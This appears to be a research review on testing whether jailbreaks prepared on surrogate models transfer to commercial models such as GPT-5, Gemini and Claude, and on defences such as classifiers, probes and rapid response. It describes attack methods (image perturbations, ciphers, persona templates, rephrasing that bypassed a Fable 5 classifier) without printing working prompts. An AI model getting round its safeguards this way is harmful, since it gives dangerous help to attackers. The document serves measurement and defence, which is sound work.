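Probing the target raised the success rate by four to six percentage points. The confidence intervals overlap for all three models, and even the combined results, 84.0% with probing and 79.3% without, each from 300 attempts, are inconclusive. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The success rate was higher with probing on every model, so the advantage may well be real, but it is small. At 121 queries per image, each additional success required roughly 2,000 queries on Claude and 3,000 on the other two.

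On Claude, probing some model before the attack mattered much more than whether that model was the target. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 19% without the information from probing, and using a surrogate model's information instead recovered most of the loss. On GPT-5 and Gemini, earlier methods succeeded about as often without such probing.

The attack's settings also affected its success more than the choice of surrogate model did. Its success rate on Claude ranged from 53% to 68%, depending on how the method weighted the signals from the surrogate. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose at least one default setting by comparing results on the three commercial models. So although the surrogate version sent no queries to the target while preparing each image, its design was based partly on earlier results from those targets.

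None of these attacks is a jailbreak. In one example, the user asks for an ordinary description of a picture of birds, and the models describe a rusty metal object in water. The models have no reason to refuse, and nobody receives harmful help. The percentages therefore don't show how often a jailbreak prepared on a surrogate would work on GPT-5, Gemini or Claude.

The success rates also rest on a lenient standard for misdescription. An attack counted as a success if the description of the altered picture scored at least 0.3 for similarity to a description of the intended scene. Human raters mostly agreed with these decisions, but raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the target-probing version's success rate to 69% on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report results for the surrogate version at 0.5, so the gap between the two versions could be larger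 or smaller at that threshold.

The results show that small changes to images can transfer between commercial models, so the failure of image jailbreaks in 2024 doesn't mean that such changes never transfer. The results may differ because a wrong description only requires the model to misread the picture, while a jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. That training might affect models differently even if they process images in similar ways.

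The closest comparison for real jailbreaks is the bandit experiment, where exploring on a smaller Gemma model worked almost as well as exploring on the Gemma target. But the two models are from the same family, so the smaller one was an unusually good surrogate. A surrogate is more likely to mislead an attacker when the target has unusual weaknesses, as GPT-OSS-20B does.

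## How should transfer to commercial models be tested?

An attacker or safety researcher can use a surrogate model to guess whether a prompt will work on a commercial model, but has to try it on the commercial model to find out. This test is easy to get wrong because researchers don't control the commercial model, which may change during the experiment. Ordinary choices about which prompts to test, how many attempts to allow and how to judge the responses can also raise the measured success rate without improving the attack.

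*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which researchers construct on the target model, from transfer attacks, which they construct on another model. The two success rates measure different things, so a transfer test has to use attacks prepared without using the target.

### A test in six steps

For a one-shot attack, a sound test could run as follows:

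1. Finish every prompt on the source models (the surrogates) before sending anything to the commercial model. Save the prompts in a dated file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Others can then check that the prompts stayed the same, without seeing them beforehand.
2. Choose the judge, the threshold for success and the number of attempts per request, also before the first target call.
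3. Test each harmful request in plain words as well, with the same settings and the same number of attempts.
4. Send the jailbreaks and the plain requests in random order over the same period. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change should affect both about equally.
5. Record the exact model version, the date and time, the system prompt, the safety settings and the sampling settings. Keep every response, including blocked and empty ones, and count automatic retries as attempts.
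6. Report the results for every source and every target, including those where nothing worked.

Keeping the prompts fixed isn't quite enough if earlier results from the same target shaped the method, as they did for the image attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. A report should mention any such results.

The record should also state whether the researchers used the developer's own API, a gateway that passes requests on to several providers, or the consumer product. Each may add its own system prompt and filters, so a prompt that works through an API may not work in the chat product, and vice versa. Franco's study used a gateway, which is one reason its empty responses are hard to interpret.

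Retries are easy to overlook. When Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 published attacks, their version of one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 68% in the original paper. They attribute the gain partly to stronger retries. Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published rate to 20 points above it. These differences nearly cancelled out on average, but a typical attack was off by nearly six points. Researchers comparing a new attack with an old one should therefore run both rather than copy the old figure.

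Generalising from one target is just as risky. In tests by Fang and colleagues, one attack succeeded on 0% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B but 94% of requests to GPT-5.1.

### Why the plain request needs equal attempts

Comparing a jailbreak with the plain request shows how much the jailbreak adds, but only if testers try both the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison on a Llama 2 model in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack counted as a success if the response a scoring model picked from 392 was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

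To test repetition without any jailbreak, they then sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

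*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar experiment at a more ordinary temperature. None of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded with one attempt each, but half did with 100 attempts each, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The right baseline for a one-shot attack is therefore one attempt at the plain request.

### Overall and conditional transfer

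Reports of transfer can use either of two denominators. Suppose researchers prepare one prompt for each of 100 requests on a source model, then send all 100 prompts to the target once. These counts are invented:

| | Worked on target | Failed on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on source | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Failed on source | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The target gave harmful help on 26 of the 100 requests, an overall rate of 26%. Of the 40 prompts that worked on the source, 20 also worked on the target, a conditional rate of 50%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who took a headline of "50% transfer" to mean half of all requests would think the threat was roughly twice as large as it is.

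The conditional rate is useful to an attacker who can discard prompts that fail on the source. They would send 40 prompts, get 20 successes and leave 60 requests unattempted. The table also indicates that results on the source helped predict results on the target, since prompts that failed on the source worked on the target only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for those that succeeded. Some of that difference may come from easy requests, which tend to succeed on both models.

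The conditional rate can also be high when the source model is very hard to jailbreak. If only ten prompts work on the source and eight of those also work on the target, the conditional rate is 80%, but an attacker who relies on the source gets only eight successes. Researchers should publish all four counts for each pair of models so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Small samples

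Suppose a prompt succeeds on 31 of 50 requests, or 62%. If those requests are a random sample of the kind the researchers care about, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%. The calculation uses Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. The data therefore don't settle whether the prompt works more than half the time. With 200 requests and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 55–68%.

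Sending each of the 50 requests ten times would measure more precisely how often each one succeeds, but the 500 responses would add little information about requests outside the sample.

Failures need the same caution, because a prompt with a true success rate of 6% would fail on all 50 requests about 5% of the time. Finding no transfer in 50 requests therefore doesn't rule out a small rate of transfer, which could matter on models where one-shot attacks seldom work.

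### Choosing the best prompt

A confidence interval doesn't correct for selecting the prompt that scored best. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on the same 50 requests, and each has a true success rate of 10%. The prompts will average five successes, but the luckiest will typically have about nine. It will appear to succeed 18% of the time even though it is no better than the others, and its confidence interval will run from about 10% to 31%, with the true rate at the very bottom.

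The remedy is to retest the winner on fresh requests, where its expected success rate falls back to 10%. If the researchers chose it using the commercial target's answers, they should also report the 1,000 target calls this took. Those calls are reconnaissance on the target, so the result is no longer a pure transfer test.

Some differences between versions of an attack are real, and retesting won't remove them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of a cipher attack on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average across all 36 was about 16%. They propose reporting the gap as a fraction of the best result:

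(best − average) / best = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80.

A value near zero means the headline result is typical of the attack, and a value near one means it is exceptional. Maple and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting, which was 100% here. That figure allows up to 36 attempts per request, so it describes an attacker who can retry rather than a one-shot attack.

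The average has a weakness too, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. In this attack's best setting, the cipher left every letter unchanged. The six settings that did this averaged 66%, while the 30 that changed at least some letters averaged about 6%. Comparing these results with those for the plain request would help show whether the cipher contributed anything.

### How judges change the result

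A keyword judge of the kind Helm and colleagues used, which only checks for refusal phrases, takes little compute and always scores the same response the same way, but it can badly overstate success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by this method and 2.7% of the time under a judge that scored the content. In a review of 50 responses from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which helps explain the gap.

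The content judge followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring rubric. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is how convincing the response is. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is anything above 0.5. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and just miss it.

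Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. A trained classifier in the same experiment scored the translation attacks at 62.7%, far higher than the rubric did, but scored an attack based on nested fictional scenes at zero, compared with 37.3% under the rubric. The model that applied the rubric had also helped run two of the attacks. One of them, PAP, ranked first under that judge with 52.7% but scored only 6.7% with the classifier. The other, PAIR, did not do especially well under the rubric, so there is no clear sign of bias. Still, a judge that played no part in the attack is safer.

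Other judges ask a language model for one overall verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared two judges of this general type with StrongREJECT and three others, using human labels as the reference. Five of the six judges ran on the same underlying model, so most differences between them came from their procedures. On 400 responses, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time. JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed 92.3% of the time.

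High accuracy can hide many false successes. Mu's second set contained 330 responses that weren't refusals, 73 of which humans had labelled successful jailbreaks. The single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate there, but labelling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. Mu's figures imply that the judge labelled about 85 responses successes, about 30 of which humans had labelled failures, and missed about 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled, so the judge's success rate of 26% was close to the 22% that humans found.

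The human labels also have limits. The three people who labelled each response in the first set agreed well but not perfectly, and the same researchers created both that set and JADES. JADES also did best on the second set, which came from a competing team, so familiarity with the data probably doesn't explain its lead. Both sets contain only English responses from older models.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

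Suppose a judge recognises a fraction t of real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction f of failures. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report

ta + f(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge is 80% accurate on each, but its measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successes on the first target, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second target looks less safe only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on its answers.

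False successes matter most when real ones are rare, as they are on the most resistant commercial models. JADES had the lowest false-positive rate in Mu's first set, 5.8%. At that rate, a target with a true success rate of 1% would have a measured success rate of at least 5.7%.

Researchers who know t and f can estimate the true rate by rearranging the formula:

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

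In the example with two targets, this gives 50% for both. But t and f must come from human labels on responses from the same target and the same kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each.

A human audit should therefore cover every target and include a random sample of apparent failures as well as apparent successes. Reviewers who check only the successes, as Franco's five-model panel did, can remove false ones but can't find any that the first judge missed. When a target has only a few apparent successes, people can read them all. It also helps if the reviewers don't know which model wrote a response or whether the request was plain.

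### Unsuitable test requests

Even a perfect judge can't rescue a test whose requests aren't harmful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, found three kinds of unsuitable request in datasets that researchers commonly use:

- Benign requests, such as a question about treating high blood pressure.
- Requests whose harm isn't obvious, such as a question about how adult websites make money. Models often answer these without any jailbreak.
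- Requests that a harmless answer can satisfy, such as whether giving someone a false alibi is illegal.

Zhang and colleagues had several language models rate the requests and had people review the difficult cases. They removed whole categories that were mostly benign, then rewrote many of the remaining requests to make them clearly harmful.

| Dataset | Original requests | Removed | Rewritten | Share changed |
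|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 500 | 150 | 38 | 37.6% |
| QuestionSet | 390 | 120 | 49 | 43.3% |
| JailbreakStudy | 40 | 5 | 8 | 32.5% |
| BeaverTails | 700 | 200 | 190 | 55.7% |

A fifth dataset, with 50 requests, needed no such changes. In the other four, Zhang and colleagues changed nearly half of all requests.

GPT-4o failed to refuse 44% of the original SafeBench requests when they were asked in plain words, but only 17% of the cleaned set. For o4-mini, the share fell from 34% to 11%. A jailbreak that had no effect could therefore have scored a success rate of up to 44% on GPT-4o with the original set, if the judge counted every answer as harmful help.

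The cleaned datasets work well for testing whether a jailbreak can overcome a firm refusal. They are less suited to estimating everyday risk, because Zhang and colleagues rewrote requests until they were blatant, and real attackers may use milder terms.

Sending the plain requests again during the main test helps show how often the target answers them without a jailbreak. Keeping only requests that the target refused once is not enough, because a model that answers a request 30% of the time will still refuse it on the first try 70% of the time. If the model then answers the jailbroken version, testers may credit the jailbreak for an answer that was due to chance.

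### Is the jailbroken answer any good?

StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can be both. Some jailbreaks may also make a model less capable, for instance because it has to decode a cipher while working on the problem. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) measured the jailbreak tax on five Anthropic models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly, without a judge of harmfulness. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and benchmark, because a real attacker would also try to get good answers.

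The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points) when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could think at length before answering.

Relative losses can understate the damage on multiple-choice tests. If a model's score falls from 60% to 40%, it loses a third of its accuracy. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model loses 20 of the 35 points it had above guessing, or 57%. The tax on the weaker models may therefore be larger than it appears.

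Much of the difference between models came from how well they could read the ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding was strongly correlated with accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly. Accuracy generally fell more with longer jailbreaks and on questions that required more reasoning. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall.

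A prompt that produces poor answers on a weak source model can produce good ones on a stronger target, so researchers can't assume that either good or poor answers on the source will carry over. They could measure answer quality on the target as Zhu and colleagues did, by placing harmless questions with known answers inside the same jailbreak. This also lets them check accuracy without producing dangerous material.

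The study's 28 jailbreaks all leave the original question intact, apart from any encoding, so they don't cover one-shot persuasion attacks, which rewrite the question and can change what is requested. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikolić and others that found losses of over 90% for attacks like PAIR and TAP on older models. It is still unknown whether current models do better with rewritten requests.

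The main experiments measured accuracy only on harmless questions, and the study covered only Anthropic's models. Picking the right option is also easier than writing a complete, correct procedure. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. There is good evidence that jailbreaks need not make a strong model much worse at answering short factual questions, but the evidence is weaker for long projects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks degrading performance when they argue that a model is safe, which is a reasonable precaution given the results for Opus 4.6.

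### What outsiders can't see

A prompt that worked in March may fail in June because the provider retrained the model, changed its system prompt, added a filter or blocked that exact wording. It may also fail by chance. An outside tester may be unable to tell which of these happened.

Unannounced changes are common enough to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers requested one token at a time and watched for shifts in its probability. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those checked. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

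Token probabilities can shift without any change to the model's safeguards. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible causes, including fine-tuning, new system prompts and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power. The method also can't detect a filter that blocks a request before the model receives it.

Recording a model's name doesn't prove which model answered, because a provider can send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model without saying so. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), such substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also change sampling settings and default system prompts without documenting them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only checks unreliable for detecting subtle substitution.

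Researchers can look for changes in a commercial model during testing by sending it the same harmless questions, and the same harmful requests without the jailbreak, on several dates. A sudden shift in the answers suggests that something other than the jailbreak's effectiveness changed, though stable answers don't rule out a narrow patch.

After researchers report a jailbreak, the provider may block that prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. A retest should include newly written prompts of the same kind as well as the original. If the original fails but the new prompts work, the patch is probably narrow. If they all fail, the fix may be broader, or the new prompts may be weaker attacks.

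### Disclosure and publication

A transfer result can reveal a weakness in several companies' products. Before publication, the researchers should privately send every affected provider the prompts, the model versions, the dates and enough responses to reproduce the problem. They should also allow time for a fix, and withhold working prompts for longer if the target is an open-weight model, since a fix can't reach existing copies.

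The published report doesn't need to include those prompts. Zhu and colleagues briefly described their 28 jailbreaks and omitted the full templates to avoid enabling misuse. Many of the jailbreaks came from submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

Withholding details makes a result harder to check. When Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks, average success was 66.5% using only the published papers and 86.3% using the original code as well. They released the code for their own system but acknowledged that it could make known attacks easier to misuse. One compromise is to publish the counts, settings and judging instructions, but share the prompts and full responses only with the provider and with independent researchers who agree to protect them. Those researchers could use the hash from the first step to confirm that they had received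 the original prompts.

A publishable claim of transfer might then read like this, with invented details:

> From 3 to 5 March, we sent one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests to version X of model C through its developer's API, with default settings and no system prompt. We had finished all the prompts on models A and B before sending anything to C. Human reviewers confirmed that C gave harmful help on 26 requests (95% interval 18–35%), compared with 9 when we sent each request once in plain words. Of the 40 prompts that had worked on model A, 20 worked on C.

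The accompanying data should give the equivalent counts for model B, list every other target the researchers tried, and state how many prompts they discarded. The claim covers one version of one model on three days in March. The researchers would need similar results from several providers to say that the attack transfers to commercial models in general.

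## What can defenders do about attacks that need one attempt?

Rate limits and bans for repeated refusals come too late when the first prompt works. The provider has to stop such an attack within a single exchange. The model can refuse, or a classifier can block the prompt or stop the answer before the user has all of it. Providers can also make attacks harder to prepare and shorten the useful life of a prompt that works. Monitoring whole accounts still helps against attackers who come back.

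### Training the model to refuse

Safety training adds no delay, and a trained model can take the whole prompt into account. But the model can fail to refuse a harmful request in a form that the training didn't cover, such as verse.

Training seems to work against well-known disguises. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three public templates that assign the model a persona. One of them succeeded in 90.2% of single calls to Vicuna but in none to GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o plainly worked 4.6% of the time. Luo and Han think the two models differ probably because developers have trained newer models against fixed personas, but they didn't test that explanation.

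Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Its safety training can therefore lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble a known disguise, such as a novelist's request for a villain's dialogue. Luo and Han left safety training out of their comparison of defences because it requires access to the model's weights, so they give no figure for how often it causes such refusals.

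### Checking the prompt

An input classifier can act before the model has written anything harmful, but it has to predict the answer from the request alone. It can therefore miss harmful requests that look innocent and block harmless ones that look suspicious.

The second problem is especially hard in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Kramár and colleagues tried to keep the cost of checking low by using probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. The probe classified the clear cases, and a language model checked the uncertain ones. This combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

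Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. An attacker who can adapt the attack on a surrogate beforehand may still need only one call to the target.

### Checking the answer along with the prompt

An output classifier has better evidence than an input classifier because it can check whether the model gave harmful help. But an answer can be hard to interpret without the question. The classifier also has to work while the model is writing, or users will wait longer for every response.

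Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded because each classifier checked only one side of the exchange. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing, and then worked on reducing the computation it needed.

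| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Production requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

*A high-risk jailbreak drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.*

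In the production version, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

The newest design adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model, if the older design added about 23%, as the original did. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production requests, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. These figures include refusals of genuine attacks.

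The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would still have turned up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounty rules and some of the questions also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in roughly 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

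This testing measured how hard it is to find a reusable jailbreak. Someone who wants one answer doesn't need a prompt that works on six questions out of eight, so the table doesn't show how often a one-shot attack succeeds. The tested classifiers also covered only weapons, so many of the requests in the Italian Institute's study, such as those for bad financial advice, would fall outside their scope.

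### Combining several guards

Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences against single-turn attacks with black-box access. They started with 19 attacks on six models and kept five that worked well. The defences were guards that check the prompt, changes to the prompt such as a reminder to behave safely, and guards that check the answer.

Their main results aren't one-shot success rates. Each attack had between 5 and 80 target calls per request, and one success was enough. But two of the five attacks use a single fixed template, and for those Luo and Han also report the average success rate of one call. On GPT-3.5, the rates were:

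| Defence | Output-style template | Template with a transferred suffix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 56.6% | 80.4% |
| WildGuard checking the prompt | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 checking the answer | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Guards that examine a single exchange can stop nearly all attempts that use a familiar template. But their developers may have trained them on similar prompts, so a new template could get past them more often.

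A second layer of defense helps most when it catches attacks that the first one misses. On Vicuna, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded on 48% of requests with two input guards, 11% with two output guards, and 4% with all four. Another attack, which hides the request inside a larger scenario, succeeded on 19% with the input guards, 56% with the output guards, and 20% with all four, so adding the output guards to the input guards didn't help.

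Small differences in these results are unreliable. On Vicuna, the input guards alone blocked two attacks completely. After Luo and Han added output guards, those attacks succeeded on 2% and 3% of requests, although an extra guard shouldn't let more attacks through.

Luo and Han chose three combinations using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of 200 harmful requests:

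| Combination | Reduction in attack success: GPT / Gemini | Borderline harmless requests rejected: GPT / Gemini | Change in answer quality: GPT / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 90.4% / 84.8% | 1.2% / 1.2% | −6.3% / −10.1% |
| Two input and two output guards | 92.3% / 96.1% | 8.0% / 7.2% | −1.9% / −2.5% |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 100.0% / 96.3% | 7.6% / 8.0% | +1.4% / −0.5% |

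*The first combination uses a different pair of input guards from the other two.*

The reductions are averages over the five attacks, which can make the guards look better or worse than they are. With only the two input guards on Gemini, the average reduction was 84.8%, but ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of requests within its 80 calls. On GPT-5.4-mini, three successful requests made the difference between 92.3% and 100%. They had a large effect on the average because two of the attacks rarely worked on that model even without guards.

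The two measures of how the defenses affect harmless requests also gave conflicting results. The two input guards rejected the fewest borderline requests, from a set of 250 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. But they lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions the most, as judged by another model against a reference. An operator who tested only the borderline prompts would choose the combination that was worst for everyday use.

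In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest combination also added an average of 2.16 seconds to each response, compared with 0.48 seconds for the four guards. The rejection rates of 7–8% on deliberately borderline prompts aren't comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic.

### Checking again after the answer

Some checks can examine a single exchange more thoroughly if they don't have to finish before the user gets the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system prompts the model to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it was, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

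On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 13 false flags for every correct one, so the priority score is important for deciding what people review first.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so a jailbreak that evaded both wouldn't lower it. A prompt that gets a model to help might also get it to classify that help as harmless. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped them improve their other classifiers. Although the method can't take back the first harmful answer, it can help a provider stop the next person who uses the same prompt.

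### Giving attackers less to work with

Providers can hide token probabilities and the model's reasoning. Seeing this information made attackers' searches much shorter in experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin, so hiding it makes it harder to prepare a prompt on the target. It does not stop a prompt that is already finished or one that the attacker prepared on a surrogate model.

Providers can block some attacks more directly by removing an interface feature. The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro depended on a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's answer. A provider that removes this feature from its own interface blocks the attack there, whether or not the attacker has prepared. This doesn't protect downloaded copies of the model.

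Restricting token probabilities or the ability to write the start of a model's answer also affects honest users. Developers use token probabilities to estimate how confident a model is, and outside auditors have used them to detect unannounced changes. Writing the start of an answer is a convenient way to make a model follow a fixed format. It can also help defenders. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used it to make an open model generate jailbreaks for training a classifier.

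Telling users that a filter has blocked a request involves a similar trade-off, because it shows developers why a product has stopped working but also shows attackers which layer to work on. Without a notice, an auditor may be unable to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal or a fault, as happened with the empty responses in Franco's study.

There is a strong case for closing the answer-writing feature to the general public on hosted models that are vulnerable to attacks through it, and a weaker one for hiding token probabilities if the main concern is one-shot attacks. Providers could restrict both to approved developers and testers, but independent researchers without approval would lose access. Luo and Han suggest that research programmes could also let testers control a model's safety settings, because providers may otherwise apply stricter filters to accounts that send many harmful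 requests, which makes results inconsistent.

### Responding after the first success

A provider that can't stop the first use of a jailbreak prompt can still try to stop later ones. In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how much a defender could learn from one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 variations for each kind, then retrained an input classifier on them.

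Averaged over three models, this reduced the success of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text also did well on the original kinds, but their performance dropped more on altered ones. But Peng and colleagues wrote the altered versions in advance, so they didn't test attackers adapting to the new classifier. They also assumed that the defender could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the attacker sends only one prompt.

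Piet and colleagues later studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions lowered the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. This worked because new jailbreaks usually resembled recent ones. A completely new kind of jailbreak could fool the detector and then enter the training data labelled as harmless.

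For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the harmful request. It attaches the reusable part to other harmful requests, sends the combined prompts to a model privately, and checks the answers. This lets the provider investigate a prompt that an attacker has sent only once. The system missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed. It is unlikely to work on a persuasive prompt written for a single request, because such a prompt may have no reusable part.

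A recent example shows what a rapid response can involve. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, simply rephrasing the request was enough. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

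The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that much less capable models could find the same flaws, which suggests the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

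Some of the extra blocking is deliberate. Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get past the classifier. This should help against one-shot reframing, because making a harmful request look ambiguous is no longer enough. But the margin also blocks many harmless requests. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic can also narrow the margin later, and has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

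A provider that learns of several new jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a draft rating scale for this, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A reusable one-shot prompt would probably score high on ease of use, but it would get a low overall rating if the attacker could get equally good help elsewhere. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

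### Testing every version

If one model resists an attack, its successor may not. The template with a transferred suffix worked in 0.1% of single calls to Llama 2 7B and 84.9% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. Persuasive prompts also got harmful help from Fable 5.1 more often than from Fable 5, and Fable 5.1's rates varied widely by subject. Developers should therefore test one-shot reframing on every version and in every category of harm.

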